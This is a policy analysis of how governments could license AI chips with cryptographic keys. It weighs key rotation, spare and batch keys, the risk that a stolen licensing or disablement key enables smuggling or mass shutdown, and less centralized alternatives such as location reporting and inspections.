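Some machines depended on a manufacturer that no longer supported them. Microsoft says only a PC's manufacturer can authorize changes at the root of its Secure Boot system. Dell's *Secure Boot Transition FAQ* says the company does not provide the necessary firmware updates for models whose service life ended before 2026. An AI chip could similarly become impossible to re-key if its maker ended support or went out of business.

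Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) reports that no PC stopped starting up when the last certificate expired. PCs without the replacements keep accepting the startup software they already have. But Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that these PCs can no longer receive new revocations, so if someone stole a key that signs startup software, they would keep trusting it. Microsoft avoided an outage because the PCs did not enforce the expiry date, but AI chips that ignored expiry dates in the same way would keep accepting licenses forged with a stolen key after it expired.

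The channel that delivers updates also depends on keys. *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* says that the certificates Windows devices use to recognize Microsoft's update servers expire in May and June 2027, and that administrators will need to act for some versions. A chip that spent two years in storage might similarly be unable to recognize its update server. It would then need a way to accept a signed update from a memory stick instead.

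CalyxOS changed its keys although no theft had been announced, because it couldn't rule out that copies of the old ones existed. On Google's Pixel phones, which CalyxOS supports, users must unlock the phone to install a different startup key, and unlocking it erases its data.

AI chips should be easier to re-key than Windows PCs in some ways, because most belong to large companies and there are far fewer models to test. But all three organizations changed their keys on their own schedule, when no thief was known to be using the old ones, and their users wanted the new keys to work.

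### The owner who refuses

A lawful owner would want new keys after the theft of a disablement or firmware-signing key, because the old key would leave their chips open to sabotage. If a licensing key is stolen, however, the people running chips on forged licenses have the most to lose from an update that replaces the key, because installing it would switch off their own chips.

The warranty terms and easier purchase approvals that Petrie suggests as incentives would not persuade a smuggler. Nvidia could also make new versions of its software require the new firmware, just as major new releases of Windows will not install on PCs without the 2023 certificates. A smuggler would then have to choose between running old software and giving up the forged licenses. The pressure to update would grow over time, but old software might be good enough for years.

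Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that voluntary updates are not enough to enforce new rules. They propose that each license state the lowest firmware version it permits. A chip running an older version would reject the license and stop when its current allowance ran out. Owners could delay an update only until then, so a three-month license would allow a three-month delay.

Requiring new firmware through licenses works only while the licensing key is secure. Suppose smuggled chips run firmware version 7, and version 8 contains the new trust anchor. The regulator's licenses require version 8, but a thief with the key can sign licenses that require only version 7. The chips accept those licenses because they still trust the stolen key, so they can keep running without the update that would replace it.

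A chip could use a one-way counter to record the highest minimum version in any license it had loaded, and reject any license with a lower minimum. This would work against an owner who had already loaded a license requiring version 8, but an owner who knew of the theft would stop loading genuine licenses.

Without another safeguard, re-keying would therefore restore control over new chips and those held by lawful owners but leave the smuggled chips running. If the smuggled chips' ages were spread evenly over a five-year working life, 60 percent would still be within that working life two years after the theft. Stopping them sooner requires a limit that was in place before the theft and that the stolen key can't remove.

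### Making a stolen key run out

If keys expire, the owner has to keep each chip updated, because a chip that misses an update stops working. The chip must be able to measure time or use without relying on its owner. Petrie and Aarne mention a secure clock or a cycle counter for timing licenses, and either could also make a trust anchor expire.

A chip's clock needs power while the chip is off, usually from a battery. If the chip accepted any time its owner entered after the battery failed, a smuggler could remove the battery and set the date back. If the chip instead treated a clock failure as an expiry, a dead battery would disable a lawful chip until someone supplied a signed message with the correct time. The key used to sign these messages would be another governance key to protect.

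A chip could use a cycle counter, which doesn't need a battery, to accept a licensing key for only a fixed number of cycles. A limit of 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles would last about 13 months at 1.75 GHz, so a stolen key would give each chip at most that much running time. An owner could leave the chip idle to save cycles for later, but could not add more.

The chip has to keep its total when it loses power. In Petrie's 2024 design, it could do this by counting the fuses that record used licenses. Sixty licenses of 6.6 days each would add up to 13 months. A chip without enough fuses would need longer licenses. In the 2025 design, only the variant with permanent memory in each security block could enforce the limit reliably.

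As with short-lived issuing keys, chips would stop working if officials couldn't approve a successor key in time. A regulator could reduce this risk by having the next keys put in each chip before it is sold.

### Spare keys from the factory

Suppose a chip made in 2028 contains the public halves of five licensing keys, one for each year from 2028 to 2032. It could follow these rules:

1. It accepts a license signed with its current key or a later one.
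2. When it accepts a later key, it burns a fuse that cancels all the earlier ones.
3. When it has run for 13 months on one key, it cancels that key anyway.

The regulator needs only one key at a time, and its licenses move lawful chips to the next key each year. A smuggler who buys licenses made with a stolen 2028 key can avoid the later keys but gets no more than 13 months from the stolen one. After that, the thief has to steal another key. This yearly change works even if the public keys are hardwired, provided the chip has fuses to record which ones it has canceled.

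Without the 13-month limit, spare keys would help only cooperative owners. The regulator could sign a license with the next key, but a smuggler would never load it. Publishing a spare DNS key early likewise lets willing operators switch quickly, but it doesn't make an unwilling operator give up the old one.

The spare private keys have to exist before the factory makes the chip, so they need protection for years before anyone uses them. In this design, someone who stole the 2032 key in 2028 could use it immediately. If they got one forged license onto a lawful chip, they could also cancel the four keys the regulator planned to use first. The keys should therefore be kept in separate vaults, so that a single theft doesn't give the thief five years of licenses.

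A recovery key could be safer if it only allowed switching a chip to its next spare key, not installing a new one. A thief with the recovery key could still disable the chip by using up its spare keys, but could not take control of it. The drawback is that the regulator could run out of spare keys after several thefts.

Storage also limits how many spares a chip can hold, especially with large post-quantum keys. Linington reports in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* that Microsoft plans to address this by requiring future PCs to have at least 256 kilobytes of memory for startup settings and to be able to store short digests in place of full certificates. An AI chip could likewise store a 32-byte digest for each spare key. The license would include the full public key, and the chip would check that key against the digest.

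The same plan would let an existing higher-level key approve its successor, so Microsoft would depend less on PC makers for updates. This should help with machines whose makers no longer support them. But anyone who stole the higher-level key could also approve a successor.

### Requiring two keys

In his 2024 paper, Petrie suggests that several regulators could each sign a license. If the chip needs signatures from two separate systems, one stolen key is not enough for a smuggler to run it. The regulator can then replace the stolen key on an ordinary maintenance schedule, since no group of owners is benefiting from the theft.

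The trouble is that nobody may notice. A thief with one key of the pair can't produce a working license, so no forgery will turn up to reveal the theft. The thief can wait for a chance to steal the other. Regular rotation helps because it doesn't depend on noticing. If each key has a 5 percent chance of theft a year, independent of the other, the risks over five years are:

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can forge licenses |
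|---|---|
| One key, never replaced | 23% |
| Two keys, never replaced | 5% |
| Two keys, both replaced and destroyed every year | 1.2% |

In the last case, the thief has to steal both keys within the same year. Destroying the old keys is essential because smuggled chips that never update will keep accepting the old pair. If a thief steals one old key in 2028 and the other still exists in 2031, the thief can steal it then and have both. Likewise, rotating a single key protects chips that miss the update only if nobody can steal the old private key afterward.

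In the plan Linington describes, a Windows startup file can have both an old-style signature and a post-quantum one, and a PC will accept the file if either is valid and not revoked. This keeps old and new PCs working during the change. If chips accepted a license with either signature, a thief would need only one of the two keys to forge it, so the regulator would have to end the transition quickly. The post-quantum signature combines two algorithms, which gives some protection if one proves weak.

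### Ten batches with ten keys

To see what Petrie's batch keys would achieve, suppose a million licensed chips come in ten batches of 100,000. Suppose also that each storage site has a 2 percent chance of a theft in any year, independent of the others, and that a thief who gets into a site copies every key there.

| Where the keys are | Yearly chance of losing at least one key | Yearly chance of losing every key | Average number of chips exposed per year |
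|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all chips | 2% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Ten keys at one site | 2% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Ten keys, five at each of two sites | 4% | 0.04% | 20,000 |
| Ten keys at ten sites | 18% | About 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> | 20,000 |

The average share of chips exposed is the same in every row. Using ten sites makes a theft nine times as likely, but each theft exposes only a tenth of the chips. This is worthwhile if losing control of the whole fleet would be much more than ten times as bad as losing control of one batch. The table's figure for the chance of losing every key is unrealistically low, because the sites would probably share some staff, suppliers or software.

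Batch keys also make theft less attractive, which the fixed 2 percent leaves out. If the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate were spread evenly over the ten batches, one key would unlock 46,600 of them. A theft that cost $1 billion would then come to about $21,500 per chip instead of $2,100. That is well above the $6,200 of hardware lost per attempt in the physical attack described earlier, so a smuggler might find it cheaper to attack the chips.

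The chip maker would have to ensure the even spread assumed here. If every chip sold through one country had the same key, and smugglers bought most of their chips there, that key could unlock most smuggled chips. Factory-set fuses would let the maker assign keys at random, so that one shipment contained chips from all ten batches. With hardwired keys, each batch needs a different mask, so the batches would probably be larger and follow production dates.

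If a fleet of one million chips were divided equally among ten keys, each kept at a separate site, the regulator would have to re-key only 100,000 chips after one key was stolen. But ten sites need ten sets of equipment, staff and backups. If each site held four signing ceremonies a year, as the DNS does, officials would have to run 40. A regulator trying to save money would be tempted to put all the keys in one place.

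CalyxOS made a similar trade-off by using a separate key for each phone model but encrypting them all with one wrap key. If one model's key leaked, only that model would be affected, but someone who obtained the wrap key and the encrypted files would have every key. This may be reasonable for a small project that signs its releases by hand, but for chip licensing it would bring back the single point of failure that batch keys are supposed to remove.

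## Do centralized keys create a target that outweighs their safety value?

A central licensing key is probably worth its risk if a thief could use it only to let chips run, and if governments keep their other safeguards. This is much less certain if someone could also use the system to stop lawful chips, because one attack might then do more harm than the system would prevent in decades. Nobody has measured the risk or the benefit, so these judgments rely on published arguments, experience with other government controls, and calculations with invented numbers.

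### The case against a master key

Nvidia's August 2025 statement responded to both American proposals for kill switches and Chinese suspicions. Nvidia bases its engineering argument on "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single weakness can shut down a system. A key that controls every chip violates this principle because whoever holds it can bypass all the layers at once. Nvidia accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because the phone's owner controls them, but it compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

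Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, and some of its examples are weak. It lists game consoles and casino machines among the products that use its processors, but a rule for data-center AI chips would not affect them. Its distinction between optional software and imposed controls has also become less clear. In November 2026, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a tool that "enables customers to verify" where their chips are, in the same announcement that made the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

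Nvidia's main precedent is the Clipper chip, for which the US government kept copies of the decryption keys, an arrangement known as key escrow. Officials planned to divide each chip's key between two agencies so that the system would not depend on a single key holder. Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group. The wider push for key escrow ended in 2000 under pressure from industry and some US allies. Clipper therefore shows that customers and allies can reject a government key, but too few people used it to show how often such keys would be stolen.

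*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes the fullest technical case against such keys. Its 15 authors include Ross Anderson, who also described the smart-meter attack, and Matt Blaze, who found Clipper's flaw in 1994. The paper responds to American and British officials who wanted access to encrypted messages and phones. Someone would have to hold keys that unlock everyone's data, and a thief who took those keys would have the same access. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues think both precautions are impractical because police want data quickly.

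The most relevant example from Abelson and colleagues is the tapping of phones belonging to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The unknown eavesdroppers used the interface for lawful wiretaps in one of Vodafone Greece's telephone switches, not a stolen key. A thief with a disablement key would likewise be using a control built for the authorities. When the NSA tested switches with such wiretap interfaces, it found security problems in every one. Abelson and colleagues call the number of known abuses "small but troubling", but they don't say how many wiretap systems have run without abuse, so we can't estimate a yearly risk from their examples.

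### Permission to run and permission to read

A stolen licensing key lets a thief authorize chips only until the chips stop accepting it, and it reveals no data. A stolen escrow key remains useful even after it is replaced, because it can still decrypt every message that anyone recorded while it was in use.

Licensing is also more predictable than police work, because a regulator knows which approved chips will need licenses, while police don't know whose phone they will seize next month. With numbered licenses, the regulator can therefore keep the key offline and split it, the two precautions that Abelson and colleagues expected police to give up. Petrie's main nonce design loses much of this advantage because its key must be available day and night. In 1997, many of the same experts objected to escrow systems because the systems needed keys that were "highly sensitive yet perennially available".

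Two more of their objections carry less weight for AI chips. They warned that a wiretap system is hard to test because it is used in secret, but chip owners would see every license they loaded, and researchers could test the license check openly. They also worried about complexity, because hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to build in police access. AI chips, however, come from a few companies, and O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023.

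Licensing is more dangerous than escrow in one respect, though, because lawful chips stop working if the regulator loses its licensing key. If the government had lost the Clipper keys, police would have lost some wiretaps, but everyone's phones would have kept working.

The best-known reply to the Clipper comparison does not address this danger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a location check that times a signal to place a chip within about 50 miles. It gives three reasons why this differs from Clipper. Only one of them clearly applies to licensing:

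| The Action Fund's reason | Does it apply to chip licensing? |
|---|---|
| A software update is enough, with no new hardware | To Petrie's 2024 firmware design, but not to his 2025 security blocks |
| The software can't read the customer's data | Yes, a license gives no access to data |
| Companies run the process openly, without a secret government program | Only partly, because licensing could be open but a regulator would decide who gets a license |

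The Action Fund also says that a location check can't slow or stop a chip, so it is not a kill switch. That argument doesn't apply to licensing, which works by stopping chips that have no license. The Fund adds that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but as noted earlier, the act simply does not require them.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers could exploit licensing to "render all U.S. manufactured semiconductors useless". That warning fits a stolen disablement or firmware-signing key better than a stolen licensing key, and even then it applies only to chips that accept the key.

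### Keys that chip makers already guard

Supporters can also point out that the industry already depends on central keys. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that chip companies use signatures to keep out unapproved software. Some companies also sell "operating licenses" that let the seller remotely deactivate certain features. The paper contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security processor in iPhones and MacBooks, which it calls highly reliable.

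Rohlf (2024), a security specialist skeptical of licensing proposals, accepts that the Secure Enclave has largely held up but doubts that it is a fair comparison for chip licensing. An adversary trying to escape export controls would spend far more than someone trying to unlock an iPhone. Most iPhone owners also want the Secure Enclave to work because it deters thieves, while a smuggler wants the license check to fail. Rohlf compares licensing to digital rights management, which tries to stop people from copying films or running unapproved games. HDCP and the PlayStation 3's protections, both of which were broken, are examples.

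A licensing key adds risk even though chip makers already have firmware signing keys. A chip maker signs a few firmware releases a year, while a licensing service may sign for every chip every week, and a second organization has to guard a key. But because the firmware keys exist anyway, only the risk that licensing adds should count against it.

Rohlf's main technical worry is a software bypass that works on every chip. Smugglers would use it to escape the license check, while lawful owners would keep the check running and could still lose their chips to an attack on the key. Licensing could then retain most of its sabotage risk while providing little safety value.

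### What governments might give up in return

A stolen licensing key only takes the world back to where it was without licensing, unless governments have relaxed other rules because they trusted the licenses. But supporters of hardware controls often promote them as a reason to relax other rules.

CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. The Action Fund argues that location checks would allow more exports to trusted partners. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest that good monitoring could reduce the need for broad export controls, but that confidence "might need to be extremely high" before governments removed existing controls, and that governments would probably still want several layers of defense.

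The harm from misplaced reliance therefore depends partly on policy. A government that kept its existing controls and inspections when it added licensing would lose little more than the licensing if someone stole the key. But it would have less to offer chip makers for their cooperation, since wider exports are the main commercial reward.

### A simple model

A short formula can show which of these risks matter most:

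Net yearly value = *B*(1 − *p*<sub>L</sub>*s*) − *p*<sub>L</sub>*R* − *p*<sub>D</sub>*D*

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Yearly safety value while the key is secure | 100 |
| *p*<sub>L</sub> | Yearly chance that someone steals the licensing key | 5% |
| *s* | Share of the safety value lost after that theft | 0.5 |
| *R* | Extra harm because governments relied on licensing | 50 |
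| *p*<sub>D</sub> | Yearly chance that someone steals the power to disable chips and uses it | 1% |
| *D* | Damage from that use | To be found |

The risk of theft reduces the safety value to 100 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) = 97.5. Misplaced reliance subtracts another 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which leaves 95. The system breaks even when 0.01 × *D* equals 95, so *D* is 9,500. If a mass shutdown happens once a century on average, licensing is worthwhile as long as the damage from the shutdown is less than about 95 years of safety benefits.

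All these values are invented. Changing one at a time shows which of them drive the answer:

| Change | Damage at which licensing breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 9,500 |
| Licensing-key theft is four times as likely (20%) | 8,000 |
| Theft destroys all the safety value (*s* = 1) | 9,250 |
| Reliance does ten times the harm (*R* = 500) | 7,250 |
| Safety value is a tenth as large (*B* = 10) | 725 |
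| A stolen shutdown power is ten times as likely (10%) | 950 |
| A stolen shutdown power is a tenth as likely (0.1%) | 95,000 |

The result depends mostly on the safety value and on how likely and how harmful a mass shutdown would be. Theft of the licensing key matters much less, unless reliance does enormous harm. If there were no risk of a shutdown, *R* would have to reach 1,950, or almost 20 years of safety benefits, before licensing did more harm than good. That is conceivable if governments had exported chips they would otherwise have withheld and could not get them back.

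The outage costs calculated earlier for a million H100s give the model a rough scale in dollars. This table keeps the illustrative probabilities and sets *R* at half of *B*:

| Worst event, at 1% a year | Damage | Yearly safety value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing service blocked for seven days, with seven-day licenses | $230 million | $2.4 million |
| Every chip stopped for seven days | $460 million | $4.8 million |
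| Every chip stopped for 30 days | $1.97 billion | $21 million |
| Every chip destroyed | $31 billion | $326 million |

These damages exclude losses to people and institutions that depend on the chips, such as hospitals or armed forces. Even so, the gap between the first and last rows is a strong reason not to let any signed message destroy a chip.

### How large is the safety value?

The safety value is the hardest term to estimate because much of it may come from preventing something rare. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and licensing lowers its yearly probability by one in 10,000. The safety value is then $1 billion a year, and licensing breaks even at $95 billion of damage, about three times the cost of replacing the fleet. If licensing lowers the probability by only one in 100,000, it breaks even at $9.5 billion, less than a third of the replacement cost, and the available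 evidence can't determine which reduction is right.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues don't use a formula, but they reach a compatible conclusion by reserving remote enforcement for cases where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. In the model, *B* is large enough in those cases to outweigh a small chance of a very damaging shutdown.

Officials have overestimated the need for a control before. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40 percent of wiretaps might be intelligible. Abelson and colleagues point out that this never happened, even though governments abandoned key escrow. The smuggling that chip licensing would target is better documented. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our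 chips in it." The Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. This is evidence that people break the rules, but it doesn't establish how much harm they do with the chips.

The safety value also depends on how many capable chips require a license. Rohlf argues that there is "no protection at all" unless every chip covered by the export controls has the mechanism, because an adversary will use the chips without it. This seems too strong, since relying on older or scarcer chips would still slow an adversary down. But full coverage would take a long time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and then another four years to deploy them widely.

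The sabotage risk, by contrast, begins with the first licensed chips. Once half the fleet is licensed, an attacker could stop that half, while restricted buyers could still look for unlicensed chips. If Rohlf is even partly right, licensing will be least worthwhile in those early years.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats each year separately, which suits a key that the regulator can replace within a year. If a stolen key can't be replaced during a chip's five-year life, the risk accumulates. If the risk of theft is 5 percent each year, the chance that a thief has the key averages about 14 percent over the five years. Using 14 percent for *p*<sub>L</sub> lowers the break-even damage to about 8,600. In this model, whether hardwired keys are permanent therefore matters less than whether anyone can use the system to stop lawful chips.

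The formula also leaves out misuse by the rightful key holder. A government that held the keys could stop the chips of a foreign rival or of a company it disliked. If the chance of that were also 1 percent a year and the damage were the same, the break-even damage would fall by half, to 4,750. Abelson and colleagues ask whether German and French organizations would accept a system that gave the US government access to their data when they could choose a local one. Buyers of licensed chips would face a similar choice.

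*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel will benefit if customers come to associate American chips with built-in enforcement. This is still a forecast, and the main evidence for it so far is China's reaction to the H20. If buyers did switch, fewer chips would be exposed to a stolen key, but licensing would also control less of the world's computing power.

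Finally, even if licensing did more good than harm on average, officials might reasonably refuse to risk a mass shutdown, especially if one was most likely to come during a war. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one mass shutdown over a decade is almost 10 percent.

### Designs with less central power

Breaking even only makes licensing as good as doing nothing, and it also has to be better than less centralized alternatives. In the example, if a mass shutdown would do 5,000 in damage, licensing has a net value of 95 − 50 = 45. An alternative with no shutdown power and negligible risks of its own would be better if it provided more than 45 percent of the safety value. If the damage were 1,000, the alternative would have to provide more than 85 percent.

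| Design | What a thief could do to lawful chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting without shutdown | Falsify or expose their locations | Someone else has to stop a smuggled chip |
| Licensing for exported chips only | Disrupt chips abroad by attacking the licensing service | Smugglers can buy chips at home |
| Regional licensing keys | Disrupt one region's chips by attacking its service | Regions may be careless or permissive |
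| Physical control of data centers | Nothing by stealing a key | Hidden sites and uncooperative states |

Location reporting is the closest to practical use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated checks based on signal delay on Nvidia H100s. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers might learn where governments and armed forces keep their chips, which would be a real harm even though the chips would keep working. It also notes that a location doesn't identify the user. A server in Singapore might belong to Microsoft's cloud or to a Chinese shell company. Investigators would still have to find out which, and a government could then refuse further exports to the owner.

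Licensing only exported chips would protect domestic data centers from an attack on the licensing system. The factory could burn a fuse in each export chip to turn on the license check. If exports made up 30 percent of a fleet of a million chips, destroying all the licensed chips would cost $9.3 billion instead of $31 billion. With damage of 5,000 for the whole fleet, export-only licensing would be better than universal licensing if it kept more than about 63 percent of universal licensing's safety value.

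If only exported chips carried governance controls, the effect on smuggling would depend on how easily smugglers could switch to domestic chips. Rohlf expects an adversary to take "the shortest path to the compute they require", and the largest smuggling case in Epoch AI's table involves employees of an American server maker. Foreign customers would also bear all the risk of sabotage through those controls, which might drive some of them to other suppliers. Domestic chips would still be vulnerable to the theft of a firmware-signing key if they shared that key with the export models.

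Regional keys would prevent one government from stopping another's chips through the licensing system. Abelson and colleagues reject a similar idea for phones, because an FBI key installed in phones sold in the United States wouldn't open one that a traveler brought from abroad. Licensing avoids that problem because a chip smuggled across a border would still need licenses from the region where the maker sold it.

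If three regions each have a third of the chips and guard their keys as well as a single global key would be guarded, the average number of chips exposed stays the same, as with batch keys. But damage may grow faster than the number of chips stopped, because customers can move their work elsewhere after a small outage. If damage rises with the square of that number, losing one region does a ninth of the harm of losing all three. Because any of the three keys could be stolen, the expected damage is a third of what it would be with a single global key. The regions would also need separate firmware-signing keys to get this protection against malicious firmware.

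Regional keys do little to restrain the regions' own governments, which could license any project they liked. Smugglers would also look for chips from whichever region issued licenses most freely. The design is better suited to controlling companies and criminals than to helping rival countries limit each other.

Another option is a limit fixed at the factory. CNAS describes chips that can communicate at high speed with only a certain number of others, so that nobody can combine enough of them to train a large model. If the limit is permanent, there is no key to steal. CNAS prefers a limit that the exporter can update as training methods change, but authorizing those updates would require another governance key.

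Physical control avoids keys by relying on people at each site. Officials could inspect large data centers, order an offender to shut down, and cut the power if the operator refused. Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections are meant to do for nuclear material, but doesn't have to be tamper-proof. If a million chips were spread across 100 sites of 10,000 each, quarterly visits would mean 400 inspections a year, which seems manageable.

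Inspectors who visit only once are easy to deceive. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to deceive inspectors, and then shipped the chips to China. Repeated visits at random times would make this harder, but inspectors can't visit sites they don't know about or enter a country that refuses them.

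Cloud companies can help because they can already suspend a customer without any special control in the chip. Ansari rates monitoring through their billing and usage records as deployable now, although a customer refused by one company can divide the work among several others. If regulators connected every data center's power supply to one remote switch to speed up physical control, an attacker who took over the switch could turn off every site at once, the same danger as with the smart meters.
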